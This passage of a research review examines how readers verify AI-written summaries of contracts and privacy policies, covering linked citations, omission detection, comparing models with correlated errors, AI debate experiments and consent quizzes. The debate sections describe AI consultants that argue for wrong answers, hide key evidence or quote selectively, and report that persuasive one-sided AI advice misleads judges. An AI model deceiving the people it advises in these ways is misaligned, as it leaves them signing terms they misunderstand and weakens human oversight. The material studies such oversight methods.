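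Fifteen students, nearly all in doctoral or medical programmes, each spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this tool and ten minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that answers questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory, and a grader scored the rewritten claims without knowing which tool had been used for each. The average grade for correctness was 4.13 with this tool and 3.07 with the chatbot. For faithfulness to the evidence, the averages were 4.00 and 2.87.

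Participants also opened excerpts in the papers a median of 20 times with the new tool, while with the chatbot they opened a median of two papers. One participant said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement". Participants remembered far more of the evidence after using the new tool, but this comparison is biased because the researchers chose the test items from the evidence the tool displayed.

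The students wrote more accurate claims, but the study didn't measure their trust or how often they accepted wrong claims. The researchers had told them to prepare as if they would explain the claim to a colleague, so, like the patients with their set questions, they had a reason to look at the passages. They were also much more used to reading sources than most customers are.

Readers of contracts need this kind of search because an exception may be far from the rule it modifies. A summary might state that all purchases are final and link to a clause that supports it, while a separate returns policy allows refunds for faulty goods. A reader who saw both passages would know that the summary was too broad. The tool would have to find the exception first, though, and it sometimes sorted excerpts wrongly. Its labels for supporting excerpts matched a human judge's about 74% of the time, although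 the judge agreed with all of its "contradicting" labels.

### The clause with no claim to link

Each of these displays starts from something the AI has written, so it can expose some of the errors in the example summary but not all.

| Error in the summary | Where the link leads | What gives the error away |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period of 30 days | The clause that requires 60 days | Two different numbers |
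| Right to leave early without a fee | The clause that allows this after ten days of failed service | A condition missing from the summary |
| Promise of a reminder email | Nowhere, or to an unrelated clause | A missing or irrelevant passage |
| No mention of arbitration | There is no claim to link | Nothing |

If the summary omits the arbitration clause, a customer could follow every link without coming across it. Matching source passages to the summary more accurately wouldn't help, because the links cover only what the summary contains.

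Checking the links can make a customer overconfident, because the links may not reveal omissions. Suppose ten summaries in a hundred contain a material error, and in five of those the only error is an omission. A customer who follows every link and catches every visible error will reject five summaries. Five of the remaining 95 are still wrong, so the risk has fallen from 10% to about 5%. But a customer who has just confirmed every sentence may think the risk is close to zero.

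None of the experiments described so far tested omissions. They tested errors that appeared on the screen, where participants could find them: contradictions and unsupported additions in the medical summaries, and false answers about threatened animals.

Links might even make people less likely to discover an omission. In their study of medical notes, Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that an index into a document could discourage people from reading all of it. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people using retrieved passages were faster but missed more of the key information than people searching the full text. The summary table at the top of the Behavioural Insights Team's phone contract seems to have had a similar effect.

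### Showing what the summary left out

One remedy is to link passages in the document to claims in the summary. In the interface for medical notes, pointing at a passage in the note highlights the matching claim. Holding down a key highlights every passage that has a link, so readers can see from the unhighlighted text what the summary may have left out. Two participants noticed passages they wanted to understand but that the summary didn't address. Three asked for a way to request summaries of such passages.

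These backlinks help people who are already looking at the document. They don't separate important unlinked passages from trivial ones, and nearly all of a long document is unlinked. The medical summaries were about half as long as the notes, so they could cover much of the text. A 300-word summary of a 6,000-word contract might link to only 600 words, and the arbitration clause could be in the other 5,400. TermSight avoids this by writing a linked sentence for every snippet of the contract, but the result is far longer than an ordinary summary.

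Another remedy is to list the missing points. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does this for a chatbot that answers questions about research papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts claims from the papers in advance, then extracts claims from each answer and matches the two sets. Teal cards show the matched claims from the papers. Red cards, under the heading "Claims omitted from answer", show relevant claims that the answer lacks. A bar above the cards shows how many of the relevant claims the answer includes.

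The study analysed 26 researchers at NASA, who edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. Each did one task with PaperTrail and another with a simpler interface that showed the source text when they clicked a sentence in the chatbot's answer. The comparison shows what PaperTrail's cards added to ordinary cited passages.

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface (3.68 compared with 4.22 out of 7), but they didn't edit the drafts measurably more. On a scale where 1 means an unedited draft, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Confidence didn't change significantly either. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't grade the edited drafts, so PaperTrail's effect on accuracy is unknown.

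These results may have explanations other than people ignoring omissions they can see. The red cards listed what was missing from the chatbot's answers, but participants were editing a separate draft and had to work out whether it had the same gaps. Responses took about 90 seconds on average, and the guidance was to finish each task in about 20 minutes. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more" because of it. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler interface.

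The amount of editing is also a crude measure of reliance. A customer could fix the most serious omission in a summary of the service contract by adding just four words, "disputes go to arbitration".

A list of omissions can also be incomplete. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction step on two collections of scientific text, it found 62% of the reference claims in one and 88% in the other. They attribute the lower figure to errors in the reference claims, which another model had written. A more basic limit is that PaperTrail lists only claims relevant to the user's question, which keeps the list short enough to read. A customer who asked about price and cancellation would therefore see no red card about arbitration, even though the card would be most useful to someone who didn't know to ask about it.

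A field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture gave more encouraging results. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 of the firm's research professionals used ChatGPT output to write two executive summaries. Highlights marked correct text, possible errors and omissions, with the omitted text shown in blue below the output. Three groups saw different amounts of highlighting. According to MIT Sloan, whose researchers ran the experiment with Accenture, the group that saw two kinds of highlighting had the best balance between accuracy and speed, catching more errors and omissions without taking significantly longer.

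Accenture's staff may have acted on the omissions because the display marked the text they were working on and gave them the missing material, which they could copy straight into their summaries. They were also doing their normal kind of work, over a longer period than the NASA researchers had.

The highlights are difficult to produce. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an ideal tool that would compare every output with a trusted source and mark what was wrong or missing. For the experiment, algorithms and people produced the highlights together. The researchers also left some errors unmarked to measure when highlighting led participants to detect more errors.

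So the experiment tested how people respond to a good list of omissions that was made with human help. To do the same for the service contract, a program would have to pick the arbitration clause out of everything else the summary leaves out. That requires judging which clauses matter to the customer, which the model that wrote the summary has already done badly. A second model might make the same mistake. A fixed checklist, like the 11 traps that Arbel and Becher looked for in Spotify's terms, would at least not depend on either model's judgement.

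## Comparing two summaries or two opposing arguments

A customer can also check a summary for omissions by asking for another one. Suppose they paste the service contract into a different chatbot, and its summary gives the notice period as 60 days and mentions arbitration. Because the customer hasn't read the contract, they can't tell which summary is right, but they now know two things to look up. Unlike a cited passage, a second summary can expose an omission, because it may include the missing clause. When Arbel and Becher looked for traps in simplified versions of Spotify's terms, ChatGPT and Claude left out different ones, so a customer with both versions would have noticed some of the traps each model missed.

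Comparing two summaries can't expose an error that both contain. How much that matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes, and on what readers do when two texts agree.

### How many errors a comparison can catch

Suppose one model summarises a hundred contracts and gets ten wrong. A second model summarises the same contracts, repeats six of those errors and makes four more on other contracts.

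| | Summaries agree | Summaries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary right | 86 | 4 |
| Original summary wrong | 6 | 4 |

A customer who checks the contract whenever the two summaries disagree checks eight contracts and finds four of the ten errors in the original summaries. The customer misses the other six, which are among the 92 summaries that agree, so agreement lowers the risk of an error only from 10% to 6.5%. If the two models had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on only about one contract in a hundred, and agreement would have lowered the risk to about 1%.

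Disagreement is much stronger evidence than agreement, since half of the original summaries are wrong when the two disagree. Reading a second summary can also be worth the effort. If each one takes two minutes, reading a hundred costs about $133 for someone who values an hour at $40, while catching four wrong notice periods could save $2,400. But a customer may treat agreement as confirmation and skip a check they would otherwise have made.

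### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Llama model and a closely related version that also handles images agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. This suggests that asking the same chatbot twice, or asking a closely related model, is a poor way to check an answer.

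*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that fits the contract example better. It is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. In the example, that share is 6 out of 14, or 0.43. For four pairs of models answering difficult science questions, it ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. At 0.021, fewer than one of the ten wrong summaries would go undetected. The choice of a second model therefore matters a great deal, but customers have no easy way to find out which models make different mistakes.

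A second model that makes different mistakes from the first may also make more mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models on legal questions without internet access. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time and the weakest 57.7%. If someone compared those two models' answers, the better model would be right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements, so checking the disagreements would mostly confirm the better model's answers.

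These tests asked models what they knew and gave them only a few options, so two models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. A model summarising a contract works from the text. Some of its errors may be slips, such as writing 30 for 60, which another model is unlikely to repeat. Others may come from the text. The earthquake clause in Schwarcz and colleagues' study led most human readers to the same wrong conclusion about fire damage, and it could mislead two models in the same way. Both might also leave out arbitration because they treat it as routine. None of these studies measured how often two summaries share an error or omission.

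The second model shouldn't see the first summary, because it may just agree with it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss which of two statements was true. When the panel had to reach a consensus, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 54% of the time, while copies in the majority changed theirs 5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The researchers had planted true or false beliefs in the copies beforehand, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to summaries.

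### What readers do with several answers

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether seeing several answers changes how much people trust a model. Nineteen participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question under three conditions: with one GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which matching sentences were the same colour. Their ratings of trust, mental effort and how human the model seemed didn't differ significantly between conditions.

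The experiment had 19 participants, so it could have missed all but large effects. Opposite effects may also have cancelled each other out. GPT-4 gave consistent answers about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and a participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." When it gave conflicting answers to a logic riddle, a participant concluded that it "has no idea what it's talking about". Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the fictitious AI Theta, also found that some people in their smaller study grew more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer.

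It makes sense to trust a model more when its answers agree, but the most common answer can still be wrong. One riddle asked which of three women has an elder brother. In one set of ten responses, eight began by naming the wrong woman, though several then contradicted themselves.

Swoopes and colleagues didn't measure whether participants believed right answers more than wrong ones, but Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) came closer in *One vs. Many*. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The table shows how many people switched to the answer that all or most of their passages gave, counting only those who had first answered differently.

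| Passages shown | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, with one disagreeing | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, almost everyone followed them, even people who had known the right answer. A dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their own answer, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Discrimination was close to zero in both rows. The groups are small, but the results look like general wariness, which lowers overreliance and raises underreliance together.

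Lee and colleagues found a more favourable result with their three comprehension questions. After adjusting for how many passages were correct and other differences, they found that people scored higher when two passages disagreed, though not when three did. Some participants reported that the conflict made them read more carefully. Participants could tell from the disagreement that something was wrong, but they couldn't look anything up to find out what, so they relied on which passage seemed more logical or fluent, or on what they already believed.

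People can misjudge an AI's advice even when they have the text in front of them. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which a total of 1,280 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They could read each review and see an AI's verdict, which was right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw a second opinion. When it appeared automatically, overreliance generally fell and underreliance rose, but accuracy didn't improve. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the opinion to a person or to another AI.

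The second opinions were often wrong, which may explain much of this. They all came from crowd workers Lu and colleagues had chosen by how often they agreed with the AI. The workers who agreed least agreed with it on 30% of the reviews, so they could have been right on at most 55%. Participants relied on the AI less when a second opinion contradicted it, even when the AI was right, but they didn't rely on it more when a second opinion agreed.

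In the last experiment, people could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on the AI's wrong verdicts than similar people in the control group, and didn't reject more correct ones. This was true only when the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. A customer might do better to ask for another summary when something seems odd than to get one every time. But they would have to notice that something was odd, which is hard without having read the contract.

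### Two sides arguing about an unread story

A reader can also ask two advisers to argue for different answers. Researchers have tested this to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their experiments, a judge gets a question about a story and two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The advisers have read the story, but the judge has seen it for only a few minutes or not at all, and must rely largely on the advisers' arguments and short quotes from the text. In the stricter versions, software marks quotes that match the story word for word, so the judge knows they are real.

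In a debate, two advisers defend different answers and can attack each other's cases. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Debate should help if exposing a false claim is easier than making one convincing.

The main studies used hard questions from the same collection, many of them about science fiction stories. The stories in one study averaged about 28,000 characters, as long as a substantial contract. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took arguments for each answer from their earlier study and hired freelance writers to add counter-arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people debate and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and also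 tried GPT-4 as a debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters throughout, with people as judges in the main test.

| Study | Who argued | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Quotes and up to 5 minutes' reading | 72% | 75% with no arguments |
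| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotes only | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotes only | 78% | 80% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotes only | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with no help |

Guessing would be right half the time. Only two of the four differences are statistically significant: the gains for human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study and for AI debaters in Khan and colleagues' study.

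### Why the results differ

The studies compared debate with different baselines. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges without arguments still had the quotes and five minutes with the story. Earlier work by the same group had found that the quotes alone raised accuracy, so this experiment tested whether arguments helped beyond that, and they didn't. Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% with only the question and the two answers, and 88% when they also had quotes and arguments. People who read these stories without a time limit score about 89% or better, so quotes and arguments together can replace much of the reading. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from the quotes.

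Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without an adviser. Their result shows that two opposing advisers are better than one who is wrong half the time, which is a fairly weak baseline. A customer who could skim the contract for five minutes might gain nothing from also hearing the debate.

Differences in the debaters' skill probably explain much of the difference between the AI results. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It also rarely answered its opponent's points well. Khan and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, had it write 16 drafts of each argument, and kept the draft that a model rated most persuasive.

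The ability to ask questions probably matters less. Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or just read a finished transcript, so a website could show customers a ready-made debate without expecting them to question anyone. Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, and some stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after a single round. Ordinary customers might do worse than the judges in these studies, who were practised. Khan and colleagues trained theirs for weeks and kept 21 of the 30 they had recruited.

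Skill has the opposite effect when there is only one adviser. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was worse at this, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. If these results hold for newer models, one-sided advice will become more dangerous as models improve, and a good opponent will become more useful.

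Debate also helped judges know when they were right. When Khan and colleagues' judges read transcripts of debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. People could use their confidence to decide when to open the document. But confidence wasn't fully reliable, since Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

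### Debates with no document behind them

Later studies have applied the method to facts about the world, where no single text settles the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims in front of 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

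Consultants had a large effect on people's answers, but the effects of good and bad advice roughly cancelled out in the average. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. When they started wrong and the consultant was right, 74.7% changed their minds. Across all consultancy sessions, people ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination of 21 points.

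People's stated confidence was also inaccurate after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 participants across five experiments. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants could rely only on the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

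The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but that group happened to start below 50%, so it had more room to improve. The two groups ended nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each experiment. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing, even though the debater was stronger than any in the story experiments. The obvious explanation is that people had no checked quotes, though the topics and participants differed too. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. A customer comparing arguments about a contract would therefore need to see the clauses themselves.

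### Accurate quotes that mislead

Checking that a quote is real doesn't show that it is representative. One question used by Parrish and colleagues asks what an alien ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The arguments for both answers quote the same lines from the story, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The writer defending the wrong answer claimed that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, but there are no bounty hunters in the story.

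A judge who sees only that argument has no particular reason to doubt it. The opponent points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, a fact that no quote from it could show. An opponent who had read the whole service contract could likewise tell the customer that it doesn't mention a reminder email.

Leaving out a quote can also mislead. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates even though consultants quoted more of the story, 5.8% compared with 3.5% for debaters. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but only if they find it and see why it matters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't made good use of important evidence. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters also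 often chose quotes poorly when they defended the right answer.

In the home insurance example, an adviser could quote the earthquake exclusion word for word, and software would confirm the quote. An opponent would then quote the line that restores cover for fire, and a customer who saw both could get the right answer without reading the rest of the policy.

The cited passages in an ordinary summary have the same problem. They come from the document, but a passage chosen because it matches a claim will tend to support that claim. A tool that also searches for contradicting passages can supply some of the evidence an opponent would.

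### Advocates and ordinary summarisers

These results are hard to transfer to ordinary summarisers because the consultant in these experiments has to defend an assigned answer and may hide evidence on purpose. A summariser usually has no side. If it leaves out the arbitration clause, the customer can ask how the contract handles disputes and may well get a correct answer, which a dishonest consultant would try to avoid giving. A company that summarises its own terms is closer to a consultant, because it gains if customers overlook the unfavourable ones.

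Consultants are also wrong half the time, and judges know it. Michael and colleagues' judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. The judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted about 88% of the right answers, if consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often. If readers judged 100 summaries this way and 90 were right, they would accept 4 of the 10 wrong summaries and reject about 11 of the right ones. They would be right about 85% of the time, less often than if they accepted every summary. They could still save money, because reading 11 contracts unnecessarily costs about $220 and avoiding six wrong notice periods saves $3,600. But people who rarely see a bad summary would probably be less suspicious than these judges and catch fewer errors.

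An ordinary summary might benefit from a critic that looks only for its mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a similar arrangement with AI judges. In three of five pairings of models, replacing a one-sided case with a debate cut the share of wrong answers the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject noticeably more right ones. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that knows the contract no better than the summariser would add little.

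Debates also need a question, which the experiments gave judges along with two possible answers. A customer who doesn't know that the contract has an arbitration clause won't ask for a debate about it. One solution might be to have one model argue for signing the contract and another argue against it. Arguing against it would involve looking for arbitration, automatic renewal and other terms the customer might dislike, and the model could quote the clauses. But a model can find objections to almost any contract, so people might also refuse good ones. None of these studies tested this. Researchers could do so by giving some participants a version of the service contract with no unpleasant terms and counting how many still refused to sign.

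## Comprehension quizzes before consent

A comprehension quiz can cover subjects that customers wouldn't think to ask about, such as arbitration. Before agreeing to a service contract, customers might have to say how much notice they must give and who settles disputes. The quiz can also block them from signing until they pass.

In several trials, quizzes raised scores, though often on questions that people had already practised. In the one experiment described here that turned people away for failing, more than half never passed. Whether a quiz can expose an error in a summary depends on where the quiz's answers come from.

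### What a passing score means

A quiz measures agreement with its answer key. Suppose a quiz asks how many days' notice a customer must give, and the summary gives the notice period as 30 days when the contract requires 60. If the answer key comes from the summary, a customer who believes the summary gets full marks for answering 30 and may become even surer of the wrong number. If the key comes from the contract, the same customer gets the question wrong.

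A wrong quiz answer exposes an error in the summary only if the customer finds out why the answer was wrong. A customer who learns only that 30 is incorrect may go back to the summary, find 30 there again and decide that the quiz is broken. Showing the clause from the original document would let the customer see that the summary is wrong.

The source of the questions matters too. The table shows what happens to a customer who believes the example summary.

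| Error in the summary | Quiz written from the summary | Quiz written from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period of 30 days | Answers 30, marked right | Answers 30, marked wrong |
| Right to leave early, without its condition | Marked right | Marked wrong, if a question covers the condition |
| Promise of a reminder email | Marked right | Probably no question, because the contract doesn't mention reminders |
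| No mention of arbitration | No question | Has no basis for an answer |

To cover all four errors, a quiz would need questions drawn from both texts and answers taken from the contract. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of AI-written science news, gives examples of the problem in the last row. When an article omitted a relation from the original abstract or stated it imprecisely, its readers found the matching question harder or impossible to answer.

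Even a quiz written from the contract can pass many customers whom the summary misled, if the pass mark allows a wrong answer. Suppose the quiz has six questions and a pass mark of five, and customers who read an accurate summary answer each question correctly 90% of the time. They pass 89% of the time. If the summary gives the wrong notice period, customers will miss that question but still pass 59% of the time by getting the other five right. To stop them, the quiz would have to require a correct answer on the notice period.

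Using a quiz to catch errors in a summary is also odd, because whoever wrote a correct answer key already knows that the notice period is 60 days and could have corrected the summary instead of testing the customer on it. A program could also compare the key with the summary before the customer saw either. A quiz therefore helps catch errors mainly when the summary and the key come from different readings of the contract and nobody has compared them. If one model writes both, it may well put 30 days in both. Human authors make mistakes too, as Schwarcz and colleagues did at first with one of their insurance questions.

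A quiz might still help by giving customers a reason to look at the contract. Set questions did this for the patients who checked summaries of medical notes, but those patients could look at the notes while they answered, whereas most consent quizzes test memory.

### Six ways to present a privacy policy

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) tested a quiz of this kind on 293 parents of children aged 3 to 8. The parents imagined deciding whether to let their child use KidsZone, a learning website the researchers had built. They saw its privacy policy in one of six forms, then answered six multiple-choice questions from memory. The pass mark was 80%, or five correct answers.

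In three groups, parents took the quiz once and could consent whatever they scored. In the other three, parents who failed reviewed the policy and retook the quiz, and could consent only if they passed. The last column combines both attempts, using the published counts.

| Presentation | Median seconds on the policy | Average first score | Passed first time | Passed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
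| Plain text | 10 | 52% | 17.4% (8 of 46) | No retake |
| Key terms highlighted | 8 | 54% | 19.1% (9 of 47) | No retake |
| Highlights and explanations | 39 | 54% | 20.8% (10 of 48) | 35% (17) |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 | 60% | 41.7% (20 of 48) | 54% (26) |
| Highlights in paced sections | 55 | 63% | 30.6% (15 of 49) | No retake |
| Highlights and explanations in paced sections | 51 | 52% | 14.5% (8 of 55) | 44% (24) |

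"Paced" means that parents had to stay on each of six pages for at least five seconds. The slides had the same minimum.

The evidence that timed slides work better than plain text is weaker than the large gap between them suggests. Average scores didn't differ significantly between the six groups. Pass rates did, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the slides and the paced sections with explanations. Strangely, parents who read the paced sections did worse with explanations than without them. They may have read the explanations instead of the policy, but explanations made no such difference when the text wasn't paced, so the result could be due to chance.

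The slides also came close to giving away the answers. One quiz question was about which "persistent identifier" the site might collect, and the answer was a web browser type or IP address. Parents had just seen a slide that listed both and explained that "these are called persistent identifiers". The highlights also covered exactly what parents needed for the quiz. This makes sense if the aim is to teach six important terms, but the quiz didn't measure what people knew about the rest of the policy. That knowledge may have suffered, as it seems to have done with the summary table in the Behavioural Insights Team's phone contract.

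Some of the scores had little to do with reading. Parents given plain text typically spent 10 seconds on a policy of more than a thousand words, yet they answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with about 24% expected from random guessing. The quiz partly measured common sense, because some wrong options were easy to rule out, such as the suggestion that KidsZone shares a child's information "only if the child wins a prize".

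All the parents had access to the full policy, and none saw an AI summary. But the slides and explanations partly served as a summary, and at least two of them included promises that don't appear in the policy. According to one explanation, if the site collected a child's contact details to answer a question, it would delete them immediately afterwards. According to one slide, the site would seek parents' consent before using identifiers for anything beyond internal purposes. No quiz question covered either promise, so a parent who believed both could still have scored 100%.

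### What a second attempt added

Parents in the three gated groups who failed the quiz learned which questions they had missed, but not the right answers. They then reviewed the policy and took the same quiz again. Of the 113 who retook it, 64.9% improved their score, but only 29 passed. Overall, 67 of the 151 parents in these groups passed on either attempt, and the other 84 could not consent. A company that turned away more than half of its customers would have a strong reason to write easier questions.

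The improvement probably overstates how much the parents learned. Only those who had scored badly took the quiz again, and some of them would have done better the second time by luck. They also knew which answers to change. On a question with four options, someone who ruled out their first answer and guessed would be right a third of the time. Retakers corrected between 45% and 52% of their wrong answers, depending on the group, which is somewhat better than guessing. In every group, they also got wrong about a fifth or more of the questions they had previously got right, so they had probably guessed many of those answers.

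The hardest question in every group was about arbitration. The correct option described a binding decision by a third party outside court, without using the word "arbitration", so parents had to know what the clause meant. Only 32.4% chose it on their first attempt, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The quiz marked wrong answers as wrong and sent parents back to the policy, which had a section headed "Arbitration of disputes". Among retakers who had missed the question, 31.5% got it right on the second attempt, about what they would have scored by guessing among the other three options.

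If a customer's summary omits arbitration, a question drawn from the contract could reveal the omission, but sending the customer back to the clause might not be enough. A plain explanation of what arbitration means would probably help more. The pass mark was also low enough that a parent could miss this question and still pass.

Requiring people to pass a quiz may also exclude some groups more than others. On the first attempt, 11.8% of parents with a high school education or less passed, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. These figures need some caution because the published rates for the four education levels average about 20%, while 24% of all participants passed. In the retake groups, a second attempt seems to have helped less educated parents most, but the numbers are small.

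### Consent after a failed quiz

In the three groups without a gate, 110 parents failed the quiz, and 107 of them (97.3%) consented anyway. Ma and colleagues conclude that a click on "I agree" can record consent without showing that the person understood the terms. This is true, but the figure doesn't show that the parents consented in ignorance. Before consenting, they had seen the correct answer to every question they missed, so they had a chance to learn that disputes go to arbitration.

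Parents in these groups who passed the quiz consented just as often (31 of 32, or 97%), so knowing the terms seems to have made no difference to the decision. The terms may not have bothered anyone, since the policy was fairly ordinary and the site was harmless. The researchers had also asked the parents to play a role, so few may have thought carefully about refusing. To show that a failed quiz signals a bad decision, a study would need a policy with a term that people reject once they understand it.

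Some of the published consent rates for parents who passed the quiz don't match the number of passes in the quiz results. The rate for the group with highlights and explanations is 70.8%, which would fit 17 out of 24, but only 17 parents in that group passed. The rate for the group that also had paced sections is 79.3%, which would fit 23 out of 29, but only 24 passed. The overall rate is 87.4%, which would fit 97 out of 111, but only 99 passed.

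The three rates are consistent with one another, so the mistake may be in who counted as having passed. If 17 and 23 are the correct numbers of people who consented, then 97 of the 99 parents who passed agreed to the policy, and the true rate is 98%. The scores given for individual parents also suggest some confusion in the data, because they include 0.14 and 0.71, or one-seventh and five-sevenths, which are impossible on a six-question quiz. The 97.3% figure isn't affected, because it matches the counts exactly.

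### Feeling informed, and the cost of being tested

Parents thought they had understood the policy well. Across the six groups, 85.4% of responses agreed with the statements "I fully read the site's privacy policy" and "I feel that I understand the privacy terms of the KidsZone app". Even in the plain-text group, the figure was 81.5%, although half of those parents had spent 10 seconds or less on the policy. The survey came after the quiz, so parents who had seen the correct answers had some reason to feel they understood the terms, but much less reason to say they had read the whole policy.

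Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, found a similar mismatch by tracking the eyes of 48 people, mostly students, as they looked at a 2,000-word social media policy. Each person saw the policy as continuous text, collapsible sections, or collapsible sections with a one-sentence preview of each. All three groups reported taking about the same care, even though their eye movements differed considerably. On average, people answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the layout made no significant difference. Those who looked at the text for longer tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of medical consent in Romania, also found that people's perceived understanding differed from their actual understanding.

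A quiz can therefore correct a false sense of understanding if people see the result, but it takes time. Parents typically spent about two minutes on the policy and quiz with plain text, and two and a half with slides. Those who retook the quiz after paced sections with explanations typically needed another 2 minutes and 23 seconds. In the plain text group, 17% agreed that the process felt like a burden, compared with 31% to 44% in the gated groups.

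These costs are small compared with the $600 renewal in the service contract example. At $40 an hour, five minutes of the customer's time costs about $3.30. If one summary in ten misstated the notice period, a quiz would pay for itself by exposing about 6% of those errors in time. But a quiz whose answers come from the summary would expose none of them.

### Practised questions in medical consent trials

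*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviews trials published up to September 2010 and covers 54 interventions meant to help people understand what they were agreeing to when they joined medical research. Only three involved tests with feedback, and two of those used scripted questions for people with mental illness. In these two trials, scores rose from 57% to 67% or 68%, but the trials had 24 and 32 participants and the gains weren't statistically significant.

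The third was a 1983 trial in which 100 elderly volunteers repeated a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong. They scored 89%, compared with 69% in the control group. Repeating the quiz may have taught people its answers without improving their understanding of the study. Nishimura and colleagues add that in many such studies only the people who fail take a second test, which makes for a poor comparison. They found more support for longer conversations with staff, which significantly improved understanding in three of six trials.

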